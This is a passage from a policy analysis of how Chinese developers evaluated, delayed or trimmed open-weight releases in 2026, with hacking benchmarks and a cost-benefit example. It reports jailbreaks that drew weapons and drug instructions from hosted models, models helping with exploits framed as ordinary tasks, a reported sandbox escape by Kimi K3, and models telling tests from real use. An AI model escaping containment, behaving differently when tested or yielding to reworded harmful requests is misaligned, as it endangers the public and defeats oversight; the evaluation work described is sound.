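GLM-5.2 was about as good as the American models at science questions and clearly behind them at hacking. If Zhipu had promised to withhold any model that solved more than half of the CTF-Archive puzzles, GLM-5.2 would have passed with 39.3%. But an attacker might get more out of the model by retraining it for misuse or removing its refusals, and CAISI did neither. Only Zhipu could have run that test before the upload, unless it gave outsiders early access to the weights.

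In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2's responses depended heavily on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, which CAISI tried with and without public jailbreaks. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without an obviously malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

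SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, published a harsher report in August. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, which could serve either research or weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields.

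The two reports seem to disagree about refusals, probably because their tasks differ. A model can recognise a request that states a criminal purpose and still help with the same work when it is presented as an ordinary technical exercise, which is how a competent attacker would present it. The disagreement matters less for open weights, since CAISI points out that its results cover only misuse by prompting.

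Other testers came to similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, leading open models had been six to ten months behind the frontier. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 was weaker on long attacks. The model was technically strong on limited tasks but solved none of the challenges in one set that required longer attacks.

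GLM-5.2's inability to complete long attacks is a reasonable argument for publishing it, and CAISI also found it harder to hijack than other open models. These results therefore don't show that Zhipu should have withheld the weights. But Zhipu gave no numbers to support such an argument when it released the model. People who downloaded it in June had to wait for results from foreign governments and private testers to learn how good it was at hacking.

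Price also affects how useful a model is to attackers, but a threshold based only on success rates doesn't account for it. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker on this test, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a short task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

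### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights came out

Outsiders had a better opportunity to test Kimi K3 before its weights were published. Moonshot released it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

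Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, so small differences on this benchmark may not mean much. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome in the test, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated company network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real network in some ways, since nobody defended it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent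 it from attempting any of this.

Separately, the research firm Frontier Security said Kimi K3 had escaped an isolated test environment developed by the UK institute and reached information outside it, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*.

The joint assessment was preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. But in a week it produced the kind of evidence a withholding condition needs, while Moonshot could still act on it. For example, a rule could have required Moonshot to withhold the weights of any model that completed the simulated network attack even once, until further tests were done. Kimi K3 would have triggered that rule. Moonshot has signed neither the AI Safety Commitments nor the Seoul commitments, so no pledge obliged it to consider the result.

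### The tests that Chinese law requires

Chinese developers arguably already have to test their models, because providers must pass a safety assessment and register with the authorities before launching many generative AI services for the public. Unlike the voluntary pledges, this requirement can delay a launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also commended some practices that Chinese rules require, including labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents.

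But the assessment mainly covers what a service says to its users. Under the regulator's standards, which China Media Project examined, developers use a bank of test questions, and violations of "core socialist values" come first among the risks. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* describes agreement with the Party's definition of safety as a substantial part of the regulator's tests. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

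A test's question bank can include questions about weapons, and a model that answers them could fail. Such a test would give users of a hosted service some protection, but it doesn't measure what a retrained copy of the model could do. A developer whose model fails can usually add a filter or more refusal training and try again, though neither makes the weights much safer to publish.

Even on hosted services, the safeguards have been weak. Staff at China Media Project used a simple, three-year-old jailbreak to get what they considered accurate instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and several explosives from DeepSeek-R1, and detailed recipes from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. According to Lingua Sinica, they tested DeepSeek on the company's own website, where its risk control system was presumably running. OpenAI closed their accounts after one such prompt. The staff didn't try to make any of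 the substances, so their tests are better evidence about whether the models refuse such requests than about how much the models would help someone make these substances.

Another problem is that the law regulates services offered to the public in China, and a company that uploads weights to an international website isn't obviously providing one. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis took a similar view of the rules as a whole, saying that they mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish risks based on what a model can do. Most companies that publish weights also run a public chatbot, so the model will often go through the assessment anyway, but passing it has little bearing on whether the weights are safe to release.

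Bodies close to the government test models more broadly. CAICT, which runs the alliance behind the AI Safety Commitments, rated fifteen models in July 2025: nine Qwen, four GLM and two DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one as a controllable risk, three as low and nine as medium, which leaves two in some other category. Most of the reported results are anonymous, so readers can't ask a developer why it published a model with a poor rating.

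CAICT also runs a quarterly safety benchmark. In April 2024 it tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but later updates were narrower, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025). CAICT doesn't publicly disclose which company's models received which scores. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models independently at the time of Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (2025).

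The government could add hacking and biology to the compulsory assessment and apply it to uploaded weights as well as services. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* includes a fictional scenario with a similar change, in which Beijing extends its licensing checks from political output to hacking ability. In the scenario, this happens only after Zhipu has released a powerful GLM 6, and the new checks apply to later models.

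## Releases delayed, withheld or weakened in 2026

Between August and November 2026, four Chinese developers held back a model's weights or weakened a model they planned to publish. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Moonshot left hacking material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent did the same for Hy4. Alibaba presented a new flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. No pledge these companies had signed required these decisions. If the companies were following private rules, the decisions are the best available evidence of what those rules are.

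### GLM-5.3: two weeks in August

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on Friday, 14 August. Customers could use it immediately on Zhipu's servers, through a coding subscription, the company's programming tool or its API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model). Zhipu wrote in its launch post, quoted in SemiAnalysis (2026), that the weights would be "publicly available soon in two weeks". It said it needed the time for safety evaluation and hardening, meaning changes that make a model harder to misuse.

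The reason was hacking. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu got all the improvement from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. As the company scaled this up, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. These are Zhipu's own results:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
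|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering errors | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into control of the machine, with credit for partial progress | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Develop working attacks within six hours, adjusted for the model's speed | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |

The gain was much larger on the two tests of exploitation. Attackers need this skill, while defenders can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

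Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, although Zhipu calls the cyber capability "emergent" on the model card, which suggests it was unintended. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu did not plan for the model to become so good at building attacks, which happened because it pursued whatever rewards the training offered.

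eWeek reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) that while Zhipu held back the weights, it limited the sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. It also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests but still help with legitimate defensive testing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights.

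The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the announced date had already passed by then, but 28 August is exactly two weeks after the launch. By 6 September, Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads of the model in the previous month, and other users had uploaded 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Zhipu had acknowledged at the launch that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

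### What the review tested

Zhipu has said very little about what happened during the two weeks. The 6 September copy of the *GLM-5.3* model card contains a long table of capability scores and careful notes on how the company ran each test. It has no refusal rates, jailbreak results or results from a copy retrained for misuse, and it does not describe the hardening. Ding and Anderson add that Zhipu carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before the upload, but do not say what the reviews looked for.

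The model card lists the same scores, 84.5% and 54.4%, that Zhipu announced on 14 August. Either the hardening did not reduce the model's hacking ability, or Zhipu published the weights without reporting new scores for the hardened version. If the hardening consisted of refusal training or of filters on Zhipu's servers, it did little to prevent misuse of the downloaded copies.

The cyber tests were demanding. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Zhipu ran them inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, with the model at maximum effort. Zhipu's scoring doesn't seem to inflate its models' results. Its ExploitBench figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are within half a point of the British and American institutes' results, as TechInformed reports them. But Zhipu ran these tests on the model as it had trained it, not on a retrained copy.

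Zhipu is not reported to have named any result that would have led it to withhold the weights. It knew the headline benchmark scores when it announced the release date, so high scores on those benchmarks evidently weren't enough to stop the release. A partner might have changed the decision by showing that the model could break into a hardened system without help, but perhaps nothing could have.

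There was a reasonable case for publishing GLM-5.3. It was well behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on both exploitation benchmarks. Open models can also help defenders when closed models block their work. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models got in the way. But on 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which competes with Zhipu, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Zhipu may have weighed all of this, but it didn't publish its reasoning.

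Zhipu also released a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters against the full model's roughly 750 billion. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released the Flash weights while the full model's were still pending, and it mentions neither a hacking score nor a safety review for Flash. Smaller models are usually weaker, so Zhipu may have had good reason to treat Flash differently, but a rule based on ability would have required it to measure both models.

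### A date in place of a condition

Under a withholding condition, whether a company publishes the weights depends on the test result. Zhipu had already promised to publish them on a particular date, so withholding them would have meant going back on its announcement. It could have asked for another month, but customers were waiting for the model, and Zhipu, a listed company, would have had to explain publicly what had gone wrong. A company in that position has a reason to judge the results acceptable.

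Zhipu could have announced a condition for withholding the weights when it announced the delay. For example, it could have promised to release them on 28 August unless a retrained copy of the model took full control of an up-to-date browser. Zhipu would have lost nothing by doing so if it was confident in the model.

A fixed delay can still be useful, mainly because it gives people time to repair their software. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, Zhipu and Chinese security teams used Zhipu's models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, which much of the internet runs on. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws and was keeping the rest under embargo while it notified the projects.

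That leaves 2,383 flaws that other people might find with the same model once they had the weights. Two weeks is not long to fix them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before publishing a flaw, and users still have to install the fix once it comes out. Zhipu's ledger tracks the status of each disclosure, so the company could have used it to delay the upload until the danger had fallen, for example until the maintainers had fixed the most severe flaws.

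The delay also lets outsiders test the hosted model before the weights are public, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3 in one week. Meanwhile, the developer can monitor what people try to do with the model on its servers. Both are useful only if the developer is prepared to act on what it learns.

Zhipu kept one form of control over GLM-5.3 after uploading it. *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (ilsoftware.it, 2026) reports that the licence requires some companies that sell access to hosted models to pass a security review by Zhipu if their revenue exceeds a threshold. noze puts the threshold at 10 billion, which exempts any European company of normal size. The clause may make a few very large hosts more careful, but hackers who download the model themselves will ignore it.

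### Kimi K3.1 Pro: trained on less hacking data

Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Beijing time. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it promised to release the weights by 4 November. It met that deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that the weights were on Hugging Face. Like Zhipu, Moonshot had set the date in advance, but it had changed the model before the launch and published a measurement of the change.

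According to Moonshot's account, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where the model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security data from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

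It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security data left in. The internal test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model is given the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must make the target run arbitrary code with the usual protections switched on. The version trained on the security data succeeded within three attempts on 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the version intended for release.

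The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do most of them. Maier considers the comparison valuable and the effect modest, which seems right. The comparison also suggests that an attacker who restored the missing training might get a model that solves about 90% of these tasks. Moonshot is not reported to have tried this before it published the weights.

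The full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, and a heavily compressed version would still need about 1.4, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. By comparison, KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for GLM-5.3. A lone hacker is therefore much less likely to run K3.1 Pro at home than GLM-5.3, though a criminal group could rent the hardware and a state could buy it.

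### Moonshot's "absolute frontier"

Moonshot also said it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Of all the statements by Chinese developers, this principle comes closest to a withholding condition. It names an ability and applies only to open weights, so Moonshot could still offer such a model on its own servers. Releasing an open Kimi model that was plainly better at hacking than every closed model would contradict it.

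The comparison is a bigger problem than the weak verb "aim". Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. The table shows ExploitBench scores for open-weight and closed models. The scores for K3.1 Pro, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from Moonshot's table, as reproduced by IT之家, and the rest come from Zhipu's.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench |
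|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public since June 2026 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Public since summer 2026 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Public since August 2026 | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public since November 2026 | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 78.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100% |

The developers may have run the test slightly differently, so small gaps mean little, but the gaps between the open models are large. The best open model's score in the table tripled in less than five months. Even after Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and better than the model that Zhipu had thought dangerous enough to delay.

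None of this violates Moonshot's principle, because it compares K3.1 Pro with all models, including closed ones. But an attacker can't use a closed model like GPT-6 Astra as freely as one he has downloaded. TechInformed notes that when the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they switched off safeguards that are active in the public versions of the American models. A closed model may score higher in such a test and still be less useful to a criminal than an open model that does whatever he wants. K3.1 Pro therefore added more to what attackers could do than its ranking suggests.

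Each time an American company releases a stronger model, the frontier moves and Moonshot's principle lets it publish a stronger model too, even if nobody's defences have improved. Wallace and colleagues described the same weakness in marginal risk, but Moonshot's test is easier to pass because it also compares against closed models. GPT-6 Astra already scores 100% on ExploitBench, so no open model can extend the frontier there, and Moonshot would need a harder benchmark for its principle to exclude anything.

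Moonshot's table gives no xdev-bench-hard scores for the closed models, so the benchmark can't be used to show that Moonshot's model is behind them. The only other models with scores are GLM-5.3, at 57.1%, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, at 85.7%. DeepSeek's model scores higher than the trimmed K3.1 Pro but lower than the untrimmed one. The trimming may therefore have kept Moonshot's model from being the strongest of the three, which is some evidence that the company took its principle seriously.

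Moonshot also argues that publishing a capable model's weights lets more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. It thinks such abilities should spread gradually. This is a fair argument for defenders who have time to use the model, but it doesn't help determine how capable a model must be before Moonshot would withhold the weights.

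### Hy4: defensive training only

On 4 November, Tencent released Hy4, which it already used in its office software. The model has 770 billion parameters, up from its predecessor's 295 billion. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company restricted cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with the owner's permission.

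Defence and offence overlap, because finding a flaw is the first step in an attack. Tencent's filter kept exploit material out of Hy4's training data but left in material on finding flaws. Zhipu concentrated on flaw-finding when it trained GLM-5.3, and the model's ability to exploit flaws more than doubled on ExploitBench. Tencent's filter may have prevented a similar increase in Hy4, but only test results could show whether it did.

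Tencent tested Hy4, and its internal security specialists found no sign that the model posed higher risks in helping users break into software or get round security protections. The company also concluded that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Zhipu and Moonshot did not mention biology in their statements about their models, so Tencent looked at a wider range of dangers than either of them. But at the launch Tencent gave no scores and did not say what baseline it used to judge whether risks were higher. If it compared Hy4 with models already on the internet, the finding covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk Hy4 adds beyond those models.

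Tencent planned to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety tests. In *Tencent Hy4*, Berliner Zeitung expected the weights within days. In mid-November, Ding and Anderson wrote that Tencent had released Hy4, but they did not say whether the weights were out. Tencent's promise of a report is welcome, because few Chinese releases come with any safety results. But if the report and the weights appear on the same day, outside experts can only criticise the release once it is irreversible. Tencent could easily avoid this by publishing the report a week earlier.

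Tencent said it was committed to "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release". This statement covers the release of weights but is compatible with any decision Tencent makes about them.

### The unnamed Qwen flagship

Alibaba went further than the others. Ding and Anderson report that it unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights, so users can't download and customise the full version. They don't name the model or give Alibaba's reason. They count Alibaba among the companies whose recent models have weaker offensive and better defensive abilities, and present the closed release alongside those changes, which makes the release look like a safety measure.

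Alibaba had already kept models closed in the spring, for reasons unrelated to hacking. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, it offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services on Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu also offered GLM-5-Turbo only as a hosted service. ChinaTalk attributes these decisions to the teams' need to make money. Chinese labs have far less investment than American ones, running a model for customers is expensive, and a company that gives away its best model has less to sell. Smaller open models can still attract customers abroad.

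The same motive would fully explain Alibaba's handling of the new flagship. Alibaba owns a large cloud business, so it gains directly when customers have to use its servers. Safety may also have played a part, but without a statement from Alibaba there is no reason to prefer that explanation to the commercial one, which already fitted its behaviour in the spring.

Withholding a model's weights prevents hackers from downloading them at launch, whatever the company's motive. The motive matters later, because a company that withholds weights to protect its income may publish them once the model is no longer worth selling. Baidu, for example, kept ERNIE 5.0 closed but had opened older generations, as ChinaTalk notes. A safety threshold would still apply to an old model unless defences had improved.

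### The four decisions as conditions

The table compares what each company is known to have done with the four criteria given at the beginning: a trigger, a suitable test, an action on the weights and an accountable decision-maker.

| Model | Trigger | Test before the weights | What happened to the weights | Decision and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Faster growth in hacking ability than expected, with no level | Hacking benchmarks, then a safety evaluation without published results | Out after two weeks, on the announced date | No named decision-maker; capability scores public |
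| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Extending the "absolute frontier" in hacking, with no score | Comparison with a version that had the security data; no known test of a retrained copy | Out on the announced date, after the trimming | No named decision-maker; comparison public |
| Hy4 | "Higher" risk in hacking and "meaningful" help in biology, with no level | Internal specialists; no scores at launch | To follow the launch | No named decision-maker; safety report promised |
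| Latest Qwen flagship | None known | None known | Not published at launch | No known explanation |

Zhipu's trigger is an odd basis for a rule because it depends on whether the rise in hacking ability surprised its staff. If they had predicted the rise correctly, the model would have been just as dangerous, but they would have had no reason to delay it. Moonshot's trigger works better because outsiders can at least check how an open model compares with closed ones. One more sentence naming a benchmark, a score and a test on a retrained copy would make it a usable condition.

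Three of the four companies spoke about danger, but all three had said they would publish the weights. Alibaba is not known to have done either. None of these cases therefore shows a Chinese lab deciding that a finished model was too dangerous for open release. By November, Zhipu staff had co-written a framework that provides for such a decision, but it appeared too late for GLM-5.3 and doesn't commit the company.

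### Safety, business and the draft export rules

Zhipu had commercial reasons for a delay too. For two weeks, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to buy access from Zhipu, which a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst described as on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". Announcing that the model was almost too good at hacking also advertised it. But two weeks of exclusive sales is not much, and Zhipu could have had them without mentioning safety, as when it kept GLM-5-Turbo closed in the spring. The safety motive was probably real, though the company may also have welcomed the publicity.

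Moonshot's commercial terms are separate from its safety measures. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a licence under which a company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year needs an agreement with Moonshot. This lets Moonshot publish the weights and still earn something from large hosts. It had no obvious commercial reason to make the model worse at hacking, since some customers would pay for that skill. This makes its safety explanation easier to believe, whereas Alibaba gave no explanation.

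The government may also have had an influence. In October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. According to The Indian Express, the draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware, and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Large language models that the authorities consider "world-leading" could face limits on deployment overseas. The draft was open for public comment in late October, and Ding and Anderson still called it a draft in mid-November.

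They describe the weaker models as "following" the ministry's draft. Moonshot and Tencent did release their models after the draft, but too soon afterward for it to be a good explanation of what they did. The ministry published it about a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. By then Moonshot had removed the data, retrained the model, trained a second version for comparison and tested both. Tencent released Hy4 a couple of weeks later, and it too had to choose its training data well before the release. Zhipu's delay came two months before the draft. The companies may have known or guessed what was coming, and the draft could have affected how much they publicized their precautions. The draft could most easily have caused Alibaba's decision, because a company can decide within hours not to upload a file.

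Beijing did not need a new export rule to intervene. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so it must have found the open release of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change this, and is more likely to do so than fear of dissidents using open models. He wrote in August, three days after GLM-5.3 launched. Officials still had eleven days to raise any objection with Zhipu before the release of the model's weights, which came out on time.

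The draft may not be mainly about safety either. Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views these abilities as strategic assets. It may therefore want to keep a valuable model at home even if the model would do little harm abroad. "World-leading", like Meta's "most advanced", only ranks a model against others. A company could have to withhold a world-leading translation model but be free to publish a dangerous hacking model from the year before, unless the separate ban on attack tools covered it.

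## What a missing condition means when release cannot be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open models. That model had more than three million downloads a month, and OpenAI could not have rolled back those copies.

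A developer that hosts a dangerous model can limit the damage once somebody notices the problem, but a developer that has published the weights can do little, so it has to base its decision on evidence from before the upload. This difference is the main reason to want a withholding condition. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that everything a developer does before an open-weight release matters more because nobody can reverse the release.

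A developer can't decide when to publish from irreversibility alone, though. It can always publish withheld weights later, and it will nearly always learn something from another month of testing, so a lab that cared only about keeping its options open would never publish anything. A developer needs to decide how much evidence is enough and which result would stop the release, and to accept that tests miss things. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

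### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose publishing a model's weights, rather than only hosting it, brings benefits worth 10 a month. A few models are dangerous, and once their weights are published, each does harm of 100 a month for twelve months, until defences catch up. If the developer only hosted such a model and switched it off after a month, the harm would be 100 instead of 1,200.

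The developer can test each model for half a month before publishing it. The test catches 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, and the developer withholds the weights of every flagged model. The table compares this policy with publishing every model immediately. It counts benefits over the half-month of testing and the following twelve months, so withholding a flagged model forfeits 120 in benefits on top of those lost during testing.

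| Term | If 5% of models are dangerous | If 2% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 5% × 60% × 1,200 = +36 | 2% × 60% × 1,200 = +14.4 |
| Delay to every model | 0.5 × 10 = −5 | 0.5 × 10 = −5 |
| Benefits lost from safe models that fail | 95% × 10% × 120 = −11.4 | 98% × 10% × 120 = −11.76 |
| Benefits lost from dangerous models that fail | 5% × 60% × 120 = −3.6 | 2% × 60% × 120 = −1.44 |
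| Net result per model | +16 | −3.8 |

Testing is worthwhile if more than about 2.6% of models are dangerous. Below that, the developer mostly delays and withholds harmless models. It could get better results by using a quick, cheap screen to pick out the more capable models and fully testing only those, since a larger share of them would be dangerous.

A delay that can't end in refusal loses 5 and avoids no harm, unless the time itself makes the model less harmful. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 resembles this case because the company had announced the release date in advance. If 5% of models are dangerous, the half-month delay would have to reduce the harm from each dangerous model by 100, a full month's worth, to offset the loss. A head start that let defenders finish half a month earlier would reduce it by only 50. The delay would have to do something more, such as letting the developer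 use the model to find and report flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.

The example also assumes that a flagged model stays available on the developer's servers and does no harm there. If the developer had to withdraw flagged models entirely, and hosting was worth another 20 a month, the lost benefits would triple and the gain of 16 would become a loss of 14. So a rule that applies only to weights can be worth having even when a ban on the whole model would not be.

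### What a written condition adds to good judgement

Sensible people could run this test and act on it without a written rule. But the 36 in avoided harm mostly benefits third parties, such as a hospital that doesn't get hacked, while the developer and its users bear the 20 in costs. A company that considered only its own interests would skip the test unless it feared for its reputation or expected a regulator to intervene.

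Staff who want to withhold a model have to argue for it while customers are waiting and a competitor may be about to launch. A written condition lets them cite a decision the company made before it knew which model would be affected. Colleagues who want to release the model then have to argue for breaking or changing a public rule, which is harder than arguing that this particular model is probably fine.

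Outsiders can also check whether a developer has met a written condition. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came a month after the upload, too late to affect the release. If Zhipu had published a threshold, the assessment would at least have shown whether the model was below it. A result above the threshold would have meant that Zhipu had broken its rule or that its own tests had missed something, and either would have been useful to know before the next release.

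The third advantage of a condition is that it gives defenders warning. They now have to estimate what will soon be available for download, and their best guide is what closed models can already do. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. It describes this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

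In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. If the lag held, open models would reach that level between August and November. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August and reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, where CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The two scores come from different testers and cover only one benchmark, but they fit the estimate.

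The estimate is still a poor substitute for a rule. It covers only hacking and rests on two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether later open models will match the April jumps, and that the test setup probably underestimates open models slightly. If a lab promised not to publish any model that could complete a particular simulated attack, defenders would know much more precisely what to expect from its releases, provided its tests worked.

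### A private rule

DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot may have an unpublished rule for withholding weights. In the example, a developer that secretly withheld every flagged model would produce the same gain of 16 as one that announced its policy. A lab that publishes no rule isn't necessarily reckless, and if its private rule is good, it may behave better than a lab that has made a vague public promise.

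But a private rule provides only the first of the three advantages, and less of it than a public rule would. Staff can cite it in an internal argument, but a manager who wants an exception only has to persuade a few colleagues instead of explaining the change to everyone. Defenders can't distinguish a lab with a strict secret rule from one that publishes everything, so they have to prepare for the worse case.

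A lab can publish its rule for withholding weights while keeping its exact test tasks secret. It has good reason to keep the tasks secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to look harmless on them.

### Marginal risk

Withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already do the same things without it, which was probably true of OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI found that the larger gpt-oss model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which people could already download, did about as well.

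The same test illustrates Wallace and colleagues' warning about many small steps. The best models, some of them open, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

In the invented example, with 5% of models dangerous, testing is worthwhile only if a dangerous release adds at least 56 a month to the harm that existing models already do. If four labs in turn publish dangerous models that each add 50, none of them has enough reason to test, and the harm rises by 200 a month. A threshold based on absolute ability would avoid this buildup.

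Labs can also point out that closed models are better at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in the British and American institutes' tests, compared with 32% for Kimi K3. On ability alone, Kimi K3's weights added nothing that closed models didn't already have.

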